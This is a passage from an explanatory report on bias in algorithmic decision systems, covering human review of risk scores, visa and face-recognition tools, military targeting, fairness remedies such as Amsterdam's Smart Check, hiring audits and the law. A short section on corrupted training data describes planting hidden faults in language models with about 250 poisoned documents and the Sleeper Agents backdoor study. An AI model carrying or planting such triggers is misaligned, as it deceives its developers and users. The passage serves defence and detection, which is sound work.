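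Cheng and colleagues examined decisions from the tool's first two years. If the county had followed the scores automatically, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points. Workers said they considered the whole report and tried to allow for the tool's limitations.

Random decisions would also narrow the gap, so a narrower gap does not by itself prove that the staff used good judgement. Suppose a tool would investigate 70% of Black children and 50% of white children. If staff ignored it in half of all cases and tossed a coin, they would investigate 60% and 50%, which halves the gap without making anyone safer. Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was designed to predict, but they point out that the staff were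 not trying to predict the same outcomes. A higher investigation rate for one group may also be justified if its children are at greater risk.

A software fault provides better evidence that staff used their own judgement. For a time, the county's system displayed miscalculated scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how staff treated correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know which scores were wrong, so something else in the files or the calls must have alerted them.

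An evaluation for the county, which Cheng and colleagues summarise, compared results with the period before the tool. It found that the tool narrowed racial disparities in who was investigated but may have widened them in accuracy. Overall accuracy rose for the children the county investigated and may have fallen slightly for those it did not. Staff improved on what the algorithm would have done alone, but it is less clear how much the tool helped them.

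### Would courts do better to follow the algorithm?

The Kentucky results could count against judges as much as against risk scores, and a court that dropped its risk tool would still have the same judges. Green and Chen cite research from Florida which found that white judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants who had committed the same crime and had the same score under the state's sentencing formula.

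The strongest case for algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three others. They trained a model on defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and compared it with the city's judges in about 758,000 cases. The model mainly predicted failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

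Because the records had no outcomes for jailed defendants, the researchers relied partly on differences between judges who received similar mixes of cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 800 of another 1,000, and 110 miss court. To test the model, the researchers can take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 the model rates riskiest. If 45 of those 100 had missed court, the remaining 800 account for 90 absences, 20 fewer than the stricter judge had at the same detention rate.

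The lenient judge released everyone in this comparison, so all the outcomes are known. But the comparison can only test which additional defendants to jail. To estimate what would happen if the model also released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. When they assumed instead that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the estimated gains shrank but did not disappear.

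In the researchers' main simulation, the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. They call the first figure a fall in "crime", which could mislead readers into thinking it measures new offences, although they found reductions in those too. Most of the gain remained when they prevented the model from jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

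Much of the possible gain would come from correcting judges' mistakes about the riskiest defendants. Judges released nearly half of the 1% whom the model rated most likely to miss court, and more than half of those released then missed it. Inconsistency also contributed. A second model, trained only to predict judges' decisions, did better than the judges. It reproduced their usual decisions without the variation from case to case, which suggests that some of that variation was noise.

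In contrast, a later analysis of the Wisconsin trial by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that replacing the judge's decisions with the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations would have made them less accurate. The assessment adds up points for nine facts about a defendant, while the New York study used a flexible model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases. Neither study shows whether algorithms in general are more or less accurate than judges.

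The New York gains are also hypothetical because the simulated court follows the model's recommendations. Kentucky's judges did not, and a legislature would have to take away much of their discretion to make them do so, which would also lose whatever the best judges add.

### Conditions for effective review

Reviewers can correct a model only if they have information that it lacks. In Allegheny County, caseworkers gather information and make their own recommendation before running the tool, so the score cannot shape their first impression. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the recommendation appeared beside résumés that gave participants no good reason to prefer anyone. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who outperformed the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. DWP's officials do not see the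 fraud score, but they still know that a case was referred to them for a reason.

Reviewers also need time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research which found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on software, and that being accountable to others for a decision reduces this overreliance. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes to review five résumés, a limit they consider realistic. They did not test a longer one, so it is unknown how much better participants would have done with more time.

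The authority to override an algorithm is of little use if people do not feel free to use it. Allegheny's staff could reject scores, although the county flagged the highest ones for mandatory investigation. Those scores applied to 29.3% of the children in reports that were otherwise open to staff discretion. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. A bank that rewards staff for speed and treats every override as a problem will probably get few overrides, even if its written policy allows them.

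The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the model's, had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is difficult because a judge, for example, gets feedback only on the people she releases. If she hears only about the releases that went wrong, she will probably become stricter without becoming more accurate.

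An agency can learn a lot by recording the reviewer's first opinion, the recommendation and the final decision separately. Suppose a fraud team's records show that officials cleared 30% of flagged claims from group A and 10% from group B. The model may have been wrong about group A more often, or the officials may have been more suspicious of group B. A second official could help tell these explanations apart by reviewing a random sample of flagged claims from both groups without seeing the score or the first decision.

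## Bias in military, intelligence and border systems

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and border services could also record each recommendation, decision and outcome, but outsiders would rarely see the results. There is much less evidence of bias in these systems than in those used in courts or welfare. Official documents describe how Canada sorts visa applications and how American immigration officers use face recognition, but do not give error rates by group. Work on bias in military targeting is mostly expert analysis of hypothetical cases.

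### Why the evidence is scarce

Agencies keep their methods secret so that opponents cannot evade them. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI uses, 30 of which involve face recognition by MeriTalk's count. But according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, DHS describes its low-risk office tools fully and its enforcement systems only in fragments. A commentator told FedScoop that one tool used in immigration interviews had run for a year before it appeared in the public inventory.

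The agencies themselves often do not know the outcomes. If officers turn away a traveller as a security risk, nobody learns what he would have done in the country. An army may never find out who was in a building it bombed.

Real threats are also rare, so even complete records allow only a rough estimate of how many the system misses. If a tool caught nine of ten known threats, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. If only two of the ten came from a particular group, an auditor could not usefully estimate the rate for that group. Last year's results may also overstate how well the tool works now, because opponents adapt. For example, a smuggler who notices that officers search vans might switch to cars.

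### Ten threats among a million travellers

Suppose a tool screens 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 10 are real threats. It flags 99% of threats and 1% of everyone else. On average it will flag 9.9 threats and

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

innocent people. Only about one flagged traveller in 1,000 is a threat, although the tool sounds extremely accurate.

The overall rate of 1% can hide a large difference between groups. In the table, which does not account for the ten threats, group B makes up a tenth of travellers.

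| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent travellers | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Innocent people flagged | 7,200 | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| Share of wrong flags | 72% | 28% | 100% |

A real difference in risk might explain why the tool gives group B higher scores, but even if all ten threats came from group B, all but ten of its roughly 2,800 flags would still fall on innocent people.

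Because real threats are rare, nearly everyone a screening system flags is innocent, so a group's flag rate is almost the same as its false positive rate. An agency could therefore measure the difference in false positive rates between groups by comparing how often each group is flagged, without finding out who the threats were.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms but leave group B with a larger share of them. If the second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, wrong flags fall from 10,000 to about 136. The false-alarm rate falls to 2.8% of 2.8% for group B and 0.8% of 0.8% for group A. As a result, 78 of the 136 people wrongly flagged come from group B, and its share of the wrong flags rises from 28% to 58%.

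### Visa applications in Canada and Britain

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications for temporary visas from abroad. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, analysed the department's published impact assessment, an official peer review and 3,227 posts from Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. The model is a decision tree, which applies a series of simple questions to each application. It can automatically find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer makes the final decision on every application and does not see the model's rules or analysis, so a bad rating cannot directly influence the officer.

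The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as little or none, partly because only favourable findings are automatic. But this design can still disadvantage one group. Suppose 800 eligible people apply from each of two countries, and the model clears 600 from the first and 300 from the second. Officers review the rest and wrongly refuse 10% of those from each country, which is 20 people from the first and 50 from the second. Eligible applicants from the second country are then two and a half times as likely to be refused a visa, even though the model refused nobody and the officers had the same error rate for both groups. They will probably wait longer too.

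Nobody outside the department can tell whether the real system has a gap like this. The assessment describes tests for bias, but the department has not published many of the supporting documents. Das and colleagues had no decision records either, so their study provides evidence about how the system works and how applicants experience it but does not measure any disparity.

The peer reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. Applicants do not benefit from that, and on Reddit they tried to work out the rules from each other's results, asking how much money to show in a bank account or whether an American visa would speed things up. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that another refusal would hurt their later chances. Only about 5% of the posts concerned these visas, and their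 writers could not know whether or how the model had affected their cases.

From 2015, Britain's Home Office used a relatively crude tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged it in court with the legal group Foxglove, arguing that it created a feedback loop because refusals of people from a given country would count against later applicants from that country. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case, and did not accept the allegations. The tool's use of nationality is well established, but no judge ruled on whether this was unlawful or how many people it harmed.

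### Face recognition in American immigration enforcement

Since May 2025, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces and search government databases for a match. The app's entry in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory lists NEC as the supplier of the software, which ICE gets through Customs and Border Protection. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models itself. The entry lists pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as still in progress, although officers were already using the app.

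A White House memo required agencies to stop using high-impact AI by April 2026 if it did not meet minimum safety practices. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that several of these practices were still incomplete for Mobile Fortify, which ICE uses. It is unclear whether ICE finished in time. In June, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face-recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some local police already had one.

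CBP had launched an earlier app for local police in November 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the app displayed an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go. Such an instruction doesn't show the officer how strong the match was, which makes a weak match harder to notice.

The best record of an error in the field is testimony from a CBP official, which 404 Media described in *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Officers scanned a detained woman, and the app, Mobile Fortify, returned two different names, both wrong. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, but they cannot be definitive if the same face can produce two names. One case is not enough to show how often the app is wrong, or for which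 people.

In the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that the agency's use of facial recognition disproportionately harms Black migrants. They describe agents using the app across Minnesota in early 2026, during a campaign that the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. That figure covers all arrests in the campaign, not only those that followed a scan. To measure the disparity, researchers would need the number of scans and wrong matches for each group. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an NEC product for British police in 2023 and found no significant differences by race or sex at a match threshold of 0.6 or above, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The result at higher thresholds may not hold for photos taken on a phone in the street and searched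 against different databases.

### Choosing targets in war

Some armies use software that recommends targets to a commander, and some weapons can select and attack a target without a person's approval. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how bias could affect both. SIPRI reviewed published work, interviewed five specialists and held a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. These methods can identify dangers but can't measure how common they are.

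A system may mistake civilians for fighters. In civil wars many fighters wear no uniform, so developers must choose proxies, such as using prepaid phones or moving in armed groups. But in some communities, civilians commonly use prepaid phones, and men carry guns for hunting or celebrations. A system might also read a disabled person's silence or shouting as hostile. The problem is older than AI. A SIPRI background paper (2024) cites research on drone strikes and the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Software can apply such an assumption to many more people, and may find further proxies that nobody intended.

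Surrender is also difficult to detect. The workshop considered a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. People in some cultures may surrender in other ways, and training data contains few examples of surrender because it is uncommon.

A system can also overlook civilians. Suppose it estimates a town's population from the number of active phones, assuming that 60% of people carry one. In a poorer town where only 30% do, 400 civilians produce 120 signals, and the system reports 200 people. A commander deciding whether an attack would kill too many civilians would be working with half the true number. The population can also change after the system is trained. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict.

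Misidentifying a target does not automatically violate humanitarian law, which requires armies to attack only military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take all feasible precautions. SIPRI argues that negligence can be enough to breach the duty to take precautions. A commander who acts on a flawed recommendation without further checks may violate the law even without intending to harm civilians.

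Experts disagree about how specific a description of a target has to be. Some think the law requires an individual assessment, which a profile based on age, sex and behaviour can hardly provide. Others say it leaves armies broad discretion. States also have not settled whether the ban on "adverse distinction", the law's closest equivalent to a ban on discrimination, covers attacks as well as the treatment of prisoners. Bruun and Bo (2025) expect the harm from bias to be subtler than policy debates suggest. Their article, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, presents SIPRI's analysis on the Red Cross's law blog and gives their own view, not the Red Cross's.

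Some military uses of machine learning are well documented. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to identify targets. Twenty people in one army corps used it to match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. American commanders reportedly also used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate recommendations in Gaza.

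Accounts differ on how operators used Lavender's recommendations. Early reports said that they had only seconds to decide on a strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes this as probably incorrect, and attributes how Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, whoever set that level bears much of the responsibility. None of these accounts establishes that demographic bias in a model caused a particular strike on civilians. To check, investigators would need the recommendation, the evidence behind it and a reliable account of who died, and an army at war is unlikely to release the first two.

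### Operators and wrong advice

Operators can cause harm by trusting a machine too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

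*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

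People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After adjusting for other differences, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they learn more about it.

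This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. The researchers counted every change of answer, including changes that followed correct advice. Participants had answered only 53% of the practice questions correctly, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also based on few participants, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about a third of the maximum on the scale.

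The later experiment with West Point cadets measured mistakes more directly. In trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8% of the time and members of the public of similar age and education 18% of the time (the previous section's figures were shares of all trials). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the source was well tested, while the source's description made little difference to the public. But the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in about 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public.

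Training may explain the cadets' advantage, though they also did much better in the practice rounds and had volunteered for the study. Neither experiment can show whether operators follow wrong advice more readily about some groups of people than others, because the participants judged aircraft. An experiment with people as the targets would be closer to the cases that concern SIPRI.

### Corrupted training data

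Bias can also be deliberate. Osoba and Welser warned in 2017 that an opponent could feed a surveillance system false records to create a blind spot or to cast suspicion on a harmless group.

Such a blind spot is hard to detect with the usual tests. Threats are so rare that missing one type of them barely changes the tool's overall accuracy, and test records from the same corrupted source may contain the same false pattern. Checking a sample by hand does not help much either. If 100 of a million records are false, an auditor who examines 1,000 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding one.

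Laboratory tests suggest that deliberately corrupted training data is a realistic threat. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 corrupted documents could plant a hidden fault in a language model, and that larger models trained on far more text did not require many more. The fault only made the models produce gibberish, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data. An attacker would face different obstacles with a surveillance system that learns from its own sensors and records.

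Findings on detection are mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave only when a particular signal appeared, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later detected it very reliably from the models' internal activity. However, they knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, whereas an agency would not know which blind spot to test for. An agency is more likely to find one if it records where its data came from and tests the system on separately collected cases, since an opponent would then have to corrupt both sets in the same way.

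## Tests of remedies, audits and legal rules

A developer who finds a gap between groups can change the training data, the training objective or the thresholds that turn scores into decisions. Amsterdam changed the data for a welfare model called Smart Check. In tests, this nearly equalised how often the model wrongly flagged applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, but when it screened real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Few laws require such tests. As of December 2026, the European Union's main duties are still a year from taking effect, and several US federal agencies have stopped pursuing unintentional discrimination.

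### Changing the data, the training or the thresholds

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a file holds 600 records from group A, half of them labelled fraudulent, and 400 from group B, 70% of them labelled fraudulent. The overall rate is 58%. A common method gives each record the weight

weight = records expected if group and label were unrelated / actual records

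Group B has 400 records, of which 280 are fraudulent. At a fraud rate of 58% it would have 232, so each fraudulent record is given a weight of 232/280, or 0.83. Each of its 120 honest records gets a weight of 1.4. In group A, fraudulent records get a weight of 1.16 and honest ones 0.84. These weights make the fraud rate 58% in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat signs of belonging to group B as signs of fraud. This helps if officials had labelled group B too harshly, but if group B really committed more fraud, the weights make the data less accurate.

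A developer can also add a penalty during training, so that the computer minimises

error + λ × gap between groups

Suppose one formula has an error of 10% and a gap of 8 percentage points, and another has an error of 11% and a gap of 2 points. If λ is 0, training picks the first formula. If λ is 0.5, the totals of error plus λ times the gap are 14 and 12, so training picks the second. The developer has to choose λ, the amount of error they will accept to narrow the gap by one point, because it can't be calculated from the data.

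Adjusting thresholds does not change the model. The hypothetical benefits office scores 1,000 claims from each group, and the scores are calibrated. In group A, 50 claims score 0.8 and 50 score 0.6. In group B, 150 score 0.8 and 150 score 0.6. All other claims score 0.4 or less. The office flags every claim that scores above 0.5, then considers a higher threshold for group B.

| | Group A, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.7 |
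|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| Fraudulent, flagged | 70 | 210 | 120 |
| Honest, flagged | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The higher threshold spares 60 honest people in group B an investigation, but it also spares 90 dishonest ones, whose claims taxpayers pay for. The 20 honest people in group A who scored 0.6 also have grounds to complain, because the office investigates them but not people in group B with the same score. The office could use the 150 investigations saved to check group A's next-highest claims. If 100 of those claims score 0.4, it would catch 40 more frauds but wrongly flag 60 more honest people, and group A would carry the 9% burden.

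### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

Many models can fit the same data about equally well, because features overlap and one can often replace another. A developer can therefore train a few hundred models with different features and settings, discard the inaccurate ones, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups.

Suppose a lender's most accurate model correctly predicts the outcome of 90.0% of past loans and would approve 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Another model is correct 89.9% of the time and has a ratio of 0.78. On 10,000 test loans, each accuracy figure has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the lender has no good evidence that the first model is more accurate. But if the lender compares several hundred models and picks the one with the smallest gap in approval rates, that gap will be small partly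 by luck, so the lender should measure it again on fresh records.

American credit rules encouraged this search until 2026. Under an official commentary quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by means with a less disparate effect.

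Whether a fairness requirement reduces accuracy depends partly on how good the model was to begin with. If a developer already has the most accurate model possible, adding a requirement cannot improve its accuracy and may lower it. In the threshold example, the office makes 400 mistakes in 2,000 claims instead of 370. The estimates from Broward County, where equal false positive rates meant 7% more violent crime, are also of this kind. But few real models are the best possible. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) adjusted scores in programmes for education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and reported much smaller disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy. One reason may be that people just above and just below a cut-off have similar scores, so swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy.

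Any such loss also depends on what the model predicts. In the American tax simulations, changing the prediction target uncovered more unpaid tax and removed the excess audits of Black claimants.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it flagged. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

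The city took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data-protection officer and the firm Deloitte, among others. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would review each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the claim.

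A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. It wrote in 2022 that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and officials re-investigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

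| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, but on the fourth, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that officials considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating, and when base rates differ that much, the measures will conflict. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged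 women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This did not guarantee that innocent applicants in each group would be equally likely to be flagged. If the non-Dutch share had fallen to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one, because officials had cleared a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

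The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse for the other cases. In tests, wrongful flags became almost equal between the two groups, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did an existing bias against full-time parents. The city's own bias analysis had not covered parents.

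In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model over a few months, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking out applications worth investigating. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. But according to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person also reviewed each application.

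The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Its scores were therefore too high for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the men, the rate for women would be 13.4%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

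Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project's managers had wanted another year to improve it.

People who worked on Smart Check can reasonably call the process a success, since a cheap trial (about €535,000 by the city's estimate) revealed a fault before the city had used the model on many people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. The city promised a report on their biases but has repeatedly postponed it.

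Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the project was wrong from the start because past records cannot justify suspicion of a new applicant. He had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The pilot is good evidence that error rates that are equal in testing may not stay equal in use. A city that relied on the reweighted test results would have believed the model was fair. However, the pilot tested one model with a badly chosen threshold, so it does not prove that a fair model is impossible. It also cannot settle whether a city should profile applicants at all.

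### Audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no maximum gap between groups, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability, two of the three grounds in Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

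Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. New York's state comptroller found more direct evidence of weak enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones. Employers' published audits probably also give too favourable a picture, since an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it.

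In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes a way to find the individual applicants whom a tool may have treated unfairly, which a selection ratio can't do. The auditor scores each applicant twice, once as submitted and once with the protected characteristics and their close proxies set to the values of the favoured group. If a woman scores 62, her altered profile scores 71 and the threshold is 65, the auditor flags her rejection for review. In a test on census records, with high earners standing in for successful applicants, reviewing 5% of decisions chosen this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when the same share was chosen by group membership.

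These figures overstate how well the method works, because Barach counts a decision as biased when changing the same features reverses it. An auditor would miss any proxy left off the list. Correcting the flagged decisions also left a gap that failed the legal benchmark, because features Barach had classed as merit, such as education or hours worked, correlated with sex and race.

### What sellers disclose and what auditors need

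Public agencies usually buy their software, so they depend on the seller for information about it. More than 300 American public bodies use a form called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open questions for sellers on matters such as training data and testing. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who sell or buy such software. Officials wanted the forms for assessing risk, but sellers often treated them as advertising or a formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that buyers need. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checks that sellers have answered every question, leaving individual agencies to judge the answers.

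Sellers have reasons to be vague, because the forms are often public and a frank answer could help a competitor or a plaintiff. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for starting a conversation but cannot replace testing. Their sample covers only sellers who volunteered to fill one in, and companies that refused may disclose even less.

The access an outside auditor needs depends on the question. For a paired test, the auditor only needs to submit profiles to the system and see its answers. To measure error rates, the auditor needs records of real people with their outcomes and group membership. Finding the cause of a gap usually requires the training data, the definition of the label and the threshold. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internal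 workings and its developers' documents.

Privacy law can limit outside audits. Amsterdam could not give journalists individual records, so it ran their tests on its own computers and gave them the totals. Other agencies could do the same, but outsiders would have to trust the agency's results. When Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, the journalists had no independent way to find out why.

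The record since 2017 mostly supports Osoba and Welser's advice to audit what an algorithm does instead of reading its code. Nobody could have predicted from Smart Check's 15 features that it would wrongly flag more women, and comparing scores with patients' illness exposed the bias in the American health tool. But examining outputs rarely reveals why a bias exists, and it requires a trustworthy measure of the right answer. Osoba and Welser also recommended regulatory restraint, but New York's experience suggests that even a legal duty to audit achieves little when employers decide whether it applies to them. Voluntary audits would probably be even rarer.

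### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places special duties on systems it calls high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among the fields the Act covers. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that developers will have to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation cited delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight.

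Systems already on the market on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged, so a welfare agency could run an existing model for several more years before the duties applied to it. Some of the Act's bans already apply, including one on using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. EU data-protection law and the older rules against indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, also cover algorithms.

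The same amendment made it easier to look for bias. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They may not give other parties access to it, which seems to rule out sending the records to an outside auditor and makes Amsterdam's arrangement more attractive. Such processing is optional for users of high-risk systems and for anyone working with other systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

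In Britain, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on 4 November 2026, gives more detail on the watchdog that ministers have promised for police face recognition. The watchdog would take over the work of the existing regulators and enforce standards. It would operate under a dedicated law setting out the powers and duties of police and other public bodies. Until Parliament passes that law, police still rely on general laws on data protection, equality and human rights.

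American policy has moved away from disparate-impact liability. In the joint statement of April 2024, the Justice Department and other agencies described how they would apply civil rights law to automated systems, including guidance on how hiring software could have an illegal disparate impact. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible, on the ground that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes", according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026).

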